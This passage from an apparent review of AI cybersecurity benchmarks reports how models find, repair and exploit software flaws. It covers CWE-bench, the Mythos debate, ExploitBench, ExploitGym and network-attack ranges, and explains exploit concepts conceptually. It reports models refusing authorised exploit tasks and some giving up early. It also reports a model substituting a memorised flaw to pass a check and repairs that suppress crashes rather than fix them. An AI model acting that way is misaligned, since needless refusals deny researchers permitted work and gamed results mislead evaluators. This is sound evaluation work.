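Zhang and colleagues also ran a plain fuzzer, with no language model, on the challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, so the finalists collectively found at most 56. Two simple AI agents repaired 36 of the planted flaws between them. The finalists repaired 27 of those and 16 others, for a total of 43. The finalists also found 25 real, unplanted flaws in 10 projects and repaired 12 of them.

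Each team could spend at most about $2,500 per challenge. No team used its full budget, and Zhang and colleagues put spending at hundreds of dollars per challenge.

The fuzzer's results show where language models helped. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs usually need more structure. Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in challenges where the system had access to the recent change. The models were particularly good at judging a piece of code once they were directed to it.

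The final scores are a poor measure of the teams' technical skill, and an even poorer measure of any one model's. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on proofs of concept but sixth overall, mainly because a bug in its software stopped most of its repairs from counting. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then stopped scoring, probably after a challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty. About 94% of all spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, yet the teams' scores ranged from 9.6 to 392.8.

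The final also tested false positives. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, 5 of which were false. Three teams confirmed an alert only when it matched a crash they had already produced, so they had no way to reject a false one. Two of the teams that asked a language model to judge the alerts got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

Repairs had a similar problem. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, experts rejected 38% from one simple agent and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected repairs suppressed the crash without fixing its cause.

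### CWE-bench: no description and no location

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tested much newer models on a wider range of flaws. They planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects to make 250 tasks, which cover eight programming languages and 185 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The agent gets the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but isn't told the type of flaw, its location or how many places need repair.

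The agent has an hour to repair the program. It passes if the testers' exploits no longer work and the program's normal functions still do. This tests finding and fixing together, so a failure could mean that the agent missed the flaw or that it found the flaw but repaired it badly. False positives carry no direct penalty, because an agent can rewrite any amount of harmless code and still pass as long as the program keeps working.

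Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate of the 11 agents, at 67.1%, followed by Muse Wonder at 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.2%. The lowest rate was 42.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% and cost about $0.04 per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5.

No agent led in every programming language or class of flaw. Opus 5.5 led on C/C++, Java, and JavaScript/TypeScript, while Muse Wonder led on Go and tied with GPT-6 Astra on Python. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also sorted the flaws into ten classes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led in three, Gemini 4 Argon in two, and Muse Wonder in one, with a tie in the remaining class.

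This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it sounds, because each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. With 25 tasks and four attempts at each, a score near 65% has a standard error of 5 to 10 points, depending on how consistent a model's results are across attempts at the same task. The four leaders are within three points of each other overall, so different models would probably lead in different classes even if all four had identical skills.

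The agents solved partly different sets of tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on all four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. The top three agents together solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for the best agent alone. Running the same agent more times would also produce some of that gain.

The classes of flaw differed in difficulty. The average agent scored 46.5% on flaws in logins and sessions and 44.7% on flaws in how a program handles requests from outsiders. Such flaws often don't crash a program, so weakness on them would barely affect an agent's score on a benchmark of memory errors like CyberGym.

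### Do small models find what Mythos found?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of zero-days. They included flaws in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that much of this ability was already widely available and that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws.

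Fort extracted the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, added some context and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it in full.

Readers then asked whether the models could tell when code was safe. Fort gave them the repaired FreeBSD function as well. There was also an older test with a harmless piece of web code that resembles a well-known kind of flaw. The table shows the six models with three runs on both versions of the FreeBSD function:

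| Model | Flagged the flawed function | Cleared the repaired function | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Cleared the harmless web code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | Usually |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |

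The six models found the flaw in every run on the vulnerable code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of them reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their perfect detection score is not evidence that they understood the code.

Fort also argues that no model is best at security in general, because the models' ranking changes from column to column. But each column covers a single piece of code, and different flaws of the same kind might change the ranking just as much.

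#### The reply: isolating the code is much of the work

A reader replied to Fort's *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* that the task was like telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is searching the haystack. Fort's prompts also contained hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), points out that the OpenBSD prompt told the models which operation to think about. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would do in a fully autonomous search.

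*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the objection. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with no hints, and ran each model eight times on each file. Only 3 of the 80 runs named the right function as the main finding. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. On the FreeBSD file, it named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else.

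Semgrep then gave the models just the function. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs, after almost never finding it when given the whole file. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 named at least two of the flaw's three ingredients in all eight runs and GPT-5.4 did so in six, while Gemini missed it every time. The former penetration tester says the models mostly failed even when given the function, which is too harsh for FreeBSD.

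A file is a tiny part of an operating system, so this experiment understates the difficulty of a full search. But models can do much better with a better set-up. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced both flaws and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD one, for less than $30 per file. At $30 per file, scanning the 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel (the core of the operating system) would cost about $1 million.

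#### A search of the whole kernel with cheap models

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that needs no human to isolate the code. It passes every file to a cheap model, which writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings in several rounds. With only a single prompt, GPT-OSS-20b had flagged both the file with the known FreeBSD flaw and the repaired version every time. With the review rounds, it did not flag the repaired version in any of three runs, but it missed the real flaw in one of three.

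Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed bugs in the same subsystem as the Mythos flaw, and their security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old.

Cheap models can find new flaws in a large codebase. Their precision is unknown because Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and nobody checked most of the others. Model use for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100, not counting reviewers' time. Fort doesn't claim the scanner found the harder OpenBSD flaw. An outside trial, *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the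 known flaw at first, but a second run made that result less clear.

Real searches with the full products don't settle which is better. In May 2026, Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked file-transfer program. In August, curl's founder wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find any more. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* reports that AISLE's system found six within days. In Firefox, however, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security bugs that the developers fixed in April. That was more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months.

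Mythos also did poorly at finding flaws that let one user of a website open another user's records, ranking 15th of 17 in recall in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and Mythos was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time.

Fort's experiments show that recognising a simple flaw no longer requires a leading model when the model has the relevant code excerpt. They don't show that small models match Mythos at searching for flaws, since Fort never ran Mythos on the same tasks. The dispute also concerns only discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats discovering and exploiting flaws as separate claims, and Fort accepts that writing exploits may depend more on the strongest models.

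### A search of a running cloud system

Many vulnerabilities aren't in the source code of any one program. They come from the way somebody has set up a system, for example by giving an ordinary account too many permissions. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for such mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. The imagined attacker was a researcher with normal access who wanted other people's data. AISI tried three methods:

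- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code.
- An autonomous agent explored the running system and tried to read data that a researcher shouldn't see.
- A security specialist worked with a model and approved each of its actions.

The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports that the model rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found many of them less serious than rated, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices, and others problems that another part of the platform already prevented. Because of the time spent sorting through the reports, the code review took more human time than either of the other methods.

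Both methods that used the running system found a serious vulnerability that AISI hadn't known about. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole chain for less than £150, and the entire project used less than £1,000 of model time.

An agent can test a suspected flaw on a running system. If the agent manages to read a forbidden file, the flaw is real, whereas a reviewer of source code has to guess how the other parts of the system will behave. Irregular relies on the same kind of proof in its tests on real products, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

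AISI's study is a single case and gives no count of false reports or scores for individual models, so it can't be used to rank them. Unlike tests on source code, it also shows whether an agent is detected while probing a running system. AISI's basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

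## Turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit

Until spring 2026, AI models usually failed to write a working exploit even for flaws they could easily trigger. The strongest models then began to succeed regularly. Two benchmarks from that spring, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measured how far each model got.

### From a crash to control

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks are memory errors. For example, a program reserves space for ten values and then writes an eleventh, overwriting other data. This usually crashes the program. To take control instead, the attacker has to choose which data to overwrite, and with what, so that the program keeps running and eventually runs the attacker's instructions.

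Exploit writers first look for a primitive, a small forbidden operation that works reliably, such as reading one value from a part of memory that should be out of reach. They then use weak primitives to build stronger ones, until they can read and write any of the program's memory and control what it does next. Success depends heavily on how the program has arranged its memory at that moment. The source code doesn't show this, so the exploit writer has to study the running program and keep adjusting. Some flaws never provide a primitive, and these are hard to distinguish from flaws that nobody has yet worked out how to exploit.

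Defences add work at each stage. Address randomisation moves the program's code and data to a new place every time it starts. If there are $2^{28}$ equally likely places, a guess is right about once in 270 million tries, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Attackers therefore look for a second weakness that reveals an address. A stack canary is a secret value that sits next to sensitive data. Before relying on the data, the program checks the canary and stops if an overflow has changed it.

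A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from partial control. V8, the engine that runs websites' JavaScript in Chrome, keeps the objects that a web page creates in a walled-off region of memory. An attacker who controls that whole region still needs a way out of it, often a second vulnerability. Even after escaping, the attacker controls roughly one browser tab, because another sandbox separates Chrome's tabs from the rest of the computer.

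### ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 patched V8 flaws. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for one flaw, but no input that triggers it. Software then checks for 16 separate capabilities, which fall into five tiers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report the following results:

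| Tier | What the model has to do | Which models managed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the part of V8 that the patch changed | All |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | All |
| 3 | Build primitives inside the sandbox | Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 on |
| 2 | Read and write memory outside the sandbox | Reliably, only Claude Mythos Preview, on over half the flaws |
| 1 | Take over the program and run its own code | Claude Mythos Preview, which ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws |

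Only one other entry on the leaderboard ran its own code, on 2 of the 41 flaws, and it used a proprietary scaffold. A test that stopped at tier 4, as CyberGym does, would have shown no difference between these models.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts. The grading also involves no human or AI judge, which leaves little room for favouritism. For the lower tiers, software runs the model's input on the vulnerable and repaired versions and compares the results. For the higher tiers, the exploit has to answer a challenge built into V8. The grader repeats the run with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit can't pass by relying on an address that was right once.

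The figure of 21 flaws includes every flaw exploited in at least one of six attempts. Each model had three attempts in a basic set-up and three in which the scaffold prompted it to continue if it stopped early and warned it when its 300 turns were running out. The average success rate per attempt must be lower than the figure of 21 suggests.

Lee also examined the quality of some of the exploits. The known exploits for one publicly listed flaw, CVE-2023-6702, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one attempt. Mythos Preview's exploit used a plan that Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

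### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 patched flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It must run code with rights it shouldn't have and use those rights to read a freshly generated flag. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw, and partial success earns no credit.

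In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with the target's optional defences off. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated only the tasks that a model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Flags through any flaw | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
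| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved less than 2%. The highest achievable score is unknown, because the benchmark has no working exploit for many of the flaws and some may be impossible to exploit. All the models together, including some six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks, so at least 27% of the tasks can be solved.

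Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been level on AISI's expert CTF tasks, but here Mythos Preview wrote 31% more exploits. According to Epoch AI, older tests hid its lead in exploit development because both models scored close to the maximum. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though. *ExploitGym* mentions an extra instruction file that only Mythos Preview received, while Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical.

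#### Flags through a different flaw

Models often reached the flag through a flaw other than the intended one. Usually a model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Occasionally it rejected the intended flaw as useless and searched the program for another.

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 depends on which flaws are counted. If only intended flaws count, it beat Opus 4.6 by about ten to one and GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120. If any flaw counts, its lead falls to about six to one over Opus 4.6 and 226 to 210 over GPT-5.5. The intended-flaw count is better for judging whether a particular crash is dangerous. The total number of flags is more relevant to whether a model could break into a given program, although it mixes skill at finding flaws with skill at exploiting them.

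The split between the two counts depends on the judge, which appears to be accurate. Two experts labelled a sample of 58 runs, and a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58. A judge based on Opus 4.6 matched on 56 and wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw in each of the other two. Anthropic's runs used only a Claude judge. If that judge wrongly accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate (2 in 28), about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count.

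#### Differences between targets

In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks for both ordinary programs and V8, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% for ordinary programs and 15% for V8. V8 was harder only for some of the weaker models. The paper describes V8 as substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs, but models solved fewer V8 tasks from a smaller set.

Linux kernel exploits were harder because many processes share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and a failed attempt leaves little information about what went wrong. Mythos Preview solved 12 of the kernel tasks (6%) and GPT-5.5 solved 22 (11%), while no other model solved more than one. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel even though Mythos Preview was better at exploits overall. Some of this gap could be chance, since these counts are small and each model had a single attempt per task, but GPT-5.5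 also led by 8 to 3 on the kernel with defences on.

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but better models lost a smaller share. With the defences on, Mythos Preview again solved 29% of the tasks it had solved without them, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for GPT-5.4. The largest gap was on V8, where 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 successes survived, compared with 3 of GPT-5.5's 27. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a developer version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal version. The model worked out the underlying bug and built it up, step by step, into an exploit that ran its own code. This counted as a success in the unprotected scores, but the attack no longer worked with address randomisation and the sandboxes back on.

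#### Failures from giving up, refusing or running out of time

Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it also put in far less effort, costing about $3.40 per task compared with $21.76. Transcripts show that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they concluded that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and this conclusion may sometimes have been correct. Their scores therefore reflect a tendency to give up as well as a lack of skill.

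Refusals also reduced some scores. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23 on safety grounds, even though the researchers had special access with the companies' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, as they are for ordinary users, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools.

More time helped strong models but made little difference for Opus 4.6. In runs of up to six hours, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. A two-hour test therefore understates the gap between them.

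### Results since September 2026

By September, ExploitBench was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The table also includes figures from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt from flaws of June to August 2026 | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | 39.0% |
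| ExploitGym, updated version | 30.3% | 42.4% |

#### How much of the 100% is skill?

OpenAI gives each model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws in the original ExploitBench. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt runs the model's own code. Otherwise, its mark is the number of different capabilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. The model's score is its average mark across all the flaws.

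Partial credit makes scores below 100% hard to interpret. A model that ran its own code on 21 flaws and showed eight capabilities on each of the other 20 would score

$$\frac{21 + 20 \times \tfrac{8}{16}}{41} \approx 76\%$$

GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% may therefore mean that it fully succeeded on only about half the flaws. GPT-6 Astra, however, could score 100% only by running its own code at least once for every flaw.

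GPT-6 Astra didn't always use the intended flaw. One of the 41 was CVE-2023-6702, for which Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then remembered a different V8 flaw from 2024 and used that instead. ExploitBench has no judge to reject such a substitution. OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated its score.

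#### The rebuilt version

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. The Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement describes these zero-days as V8 sandbox escapes.

The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much of the original score came from memory, because OpenAI changed several other things too. The new test includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The scoring also seems to differ. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution, so the new test probably gives no partial credit. All three published figures are multiples of 0.5%, which fits an average over 200 attempts better than the share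 of the 20 flaws that a model exploited at least once.

This difference in counting could account for much of the drop. A model that succeeds on 39% of attempts could solve up to about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, but fewer if its successes cluster on the same flaws.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% is also misleading, because the model kept reaching the test's 300-turn limit. It scored 11.5% with looser limits. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore closer to threefold than sevenfold, unless it would also have gained from looser limits.

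#### The updated ExploitGym

The updated ExploitGym has 869 flaws and keeps the model offline. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models but capped the number of tokens. The listed scores are 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Opus 5, which puts Mythos 5.1 level with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% in the spring, when the limit was two hours.

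The highest figure so far comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work that OpenAI released to approved customers in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

#### Attacks on real, defended software

OpenAI's experts also asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but gave the model no ideas. The model had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, helper copies that work on parts of the task.

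GPT-6 Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the result as an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. The model's kernel exploit took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

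In Irregular's tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against some browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's account shows that an attack on a fully hardened target is possible with a lot of time and computing power, but it covers only two targets, so it doesn't give a success rate. Irregular's and OpenAI's results may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard definition, the products may have differed, and Irregular's tests had no internet access.

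### Finding and exploiting compared

A few sources allow a closer comparison of finding and exploiting than scores from unrelated tests do.

#### The same pool of flaws

Most of the ordinary-program flaws in ExploitGym come from CyberGym. Opus 4.6 triggered 67% of the flaws in CyberGym but exploited only 2% of the ordinary-program flaws in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview triggered 83% and exploited 21%, so exploitation improved far more proportionally than triggering did.

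The two sets of flaws overlap but aren't identical, and the limits on time and tokens differed. Some flaws can't be exploited, which also makes the gap between triggering and exploiting look larger than it is. Those flaws can't explain the ninefold improvement, though, because both models faced the same ones. CyberGym results alone would have shown steady progress but not the larger change in exploitation.

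Cheng and colleagues describe the ExploitBench results as consistent with Anthropic's earlier findings in Firefox, in that every model could trigger the flaws but only those from Opus 4.6 on made progress towards an exploit. Among newer Claude models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on its Firefox 147 test.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber triggered 1,724 known Linux kernel flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 from the same set of flaws with the same scaffold. Without knowing how many flaws GPT-5.6 Sol triggered, we can't tell whether GPT-6 Cyber mainly triggers more flaws or turns a larger share of them into exploits.

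#### Forescout's four small tasks

In early 2025, the security company Forescout tested how well AI models find and exploit vulnerabilities, using only four tasks. In two, a model had to find a flaw in about 350 lines of code. In the other two, it had to exploit a small program from an online hacking game. The failure rates were 48% and 55% on the discovery tasks, and 66% and 93% on the exploit tasks.

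The 93% failure rate on the second exploit task probably overstates the task's difficulty, because Forescout let a model try it only if it had passed the first. Forescout refers to more than 50 models, but it could test only 11 of the 23 it had collected from criminal forums and similar places, which leaves 44. All four percentages fit that total. If it is correct, 15 models passed the first exploit task and 3 passed the second, so 29 of the 41 models counted as failing the second never attempted it. Exploiting vulnerabilities was still harder for these models than finding them. A person also guided the models through the exploit tasks, and Forescout didn't check for false positives on the discovery tasks.

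In 2026 Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight newer models, which worked alone with access to a command line and analysis tools. All eight passed both discovery tasks. Four passed the first exploit task, and only two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, passed the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, so its failures don't measure its skill. The other three found the flaw in the first exploit task but could only crash the program.

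The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure because the 2025 group included many small and outdated models, while Forescout chose the 2026 group from the previous year's best performers and models with strong scores elsewhere. But the newer models had no human help. There were also only two tasks of each kind, so one easier program could have changed the result considerably.

Forescout then set a harder discovery task, and the models no longer appeared better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. They had to find a serious, exploitable flaw in OpenNDS, a real program that runs login pages for Wi-Fi networks. Eight models made five attempts each. Of those 40 attempts, 5 succeeded and 28 ended in a false positive.

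| Model | Small discovery tasks passed | Exploit tasks passed | Successful searches of OpenNDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
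| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 of 2 | Refused | 0 of 5 |

Kimi K2.5 passed both exploit tasks but reported a false flaw in every search of OpenNDS. DeepSeek v3.2 couldn't exploit the simplest program but found a real flaw in OpenNDS in one of five attempts, which is weak evidence that it is better at finding flaws. Still, the table shows that finding a flaw is easier than exploiting one only for tasks of a particular difficulty. Exploiting a toy program with an obvious flaw is easier than finding a subtle flaw in a real program.

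#### Gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested the same two models on SEC-Bench Pro, which measures discovery in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1% and GPT-6 Astra 85.4%. A gain of six points looks small next to the gains on the exploit tests, but there was less room for improvement. One way to allow for this is to compare the number of successes per failure:

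| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding) | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.5-fold |
| ExploitGym (exploiting) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.7-fold |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench (exploiting recent flaws) | 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.9-fold |

For the rebuilt ExploitBench, the calculation uses GPT-5.6 Sol's score under looser limits. By this measure, performance at finding vulnerabilities improved about as much as performance at exploiting them did on ExploitGym, but much less than it did on the rebuilt ExploitBench. A gain in skill may have shown up on the newer flaws but not on the older ones. Or the rebuilt test's harder targets may have required several steps in a row, so that a moderate improvement at each step produced a large one overall.

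Other tests combine finding and exploiting a flaw in one task. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a model receives the source code of 22 targets and must retrieve a flag from each, with no description of the flaw. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Astra solved four of five runtimes (software that runs other programs) but only five of 14 programs that read files in various formats.

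SCONE-bench similarly tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave models eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. Since contracts hold very different amounts, one or two extra successes can give a model a large lead in dollars.

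## Reconnaissance and attacks across a whole network

An exploit benchmark specifies which program to attack and usually which flaw to use. An attacker outside a company has to find a vulnerable program and its flaw first, then search again inside the network without a map of it.

*AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, provides the most detailed results on reconnaissance and attacks across a whole network. It has one set of tasks for breaking in through a website and another for spreading through a network. AISI's cyber ranges involve longer attacks.

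### Finding a way in through a website

The website tasks use 15 real applications, including online shops, blogs and ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI workflows. Together they contain 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were already public, and Liu and colleagues planted 36. The other 18 were zero-days, which they reported to the developers before using them. The models don't get the source code, and the benchmark leaves out flaws that nobody could find without it.

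Liu and colleagues planted the flaws mainly to test exploration. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function in the administrators' area. A model has to get into that area and find the function before it can test anything.

Each model made three attempts at each application, with up to 150 steps and two hours per attempt. The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, averaged 16.1%. Most failures occurred because the models didn't explore far enough. They tended to stay on the front pages and common routes, and never reached the pages with the flaws. Older automatic web scanners have the same problem.

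Liu and colleagues measured this by counting the interactions needed to get from the front page to each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away, but only 11% of those six away. This isn't conclusive, since flaws deep inside an application might also be harder to exploit.

The hints provide better evidence. Telling a model which pages had flaws raised its success rate by up to 22 percentage points, even though it still had to work out which input was vulnerable and how to exploit it. Also telling it the type of flaw helped less, and not consistently. So finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it, since GPT-5.5 still failed two-thirds of the time with both hints.

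The models also explored in different ways. Most divided their steps about evenly between exploring and exploiting, while Qwen-3.7-Max spent more of its steps on exploiting. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used a specialised tool for discovering hidden pages. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may have helped, but the advantage can't have been large, because Claude Opus 4.7 mostly requested pages one at a time and did nearly as well. In 330 attempts, three at each of 110 flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded 53 times and Opus 4.7 succeeded 48 times (14.5%).

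Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws, 17 of them in at least two attempts. Combined with its average, this implies that it found 5 flaws in all three attempts, 12 in two and 14 in only one. An evaluator who ran the model once would have missed almost half of the 31.

GPT-5.5 also found a zero-day in ComfyUI that could let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to and perhaps take control of the service. The discovery earned no credit because the flaw wasn't on the benchmark's list.

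### Spreading through a network

The second set of tasks has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 are part of an attack path. The other 113 are decoys, which resemble the many machines in a real network that an attacker can't easily break into.

The model gets the address of an entry point and must take over as many machines as it can in 500 steps or two hours. On some machines, the marker file that proves control must be where only an administrator can write, so ordinary access isn't enough. The model also has to break into the first machine by itself, so these scores measure more than movement between machines.

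The table shows results without hints for both sets of tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Model and scaffold | Website flaws, average | Website flaws, at least once | Network, average | Network, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
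| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
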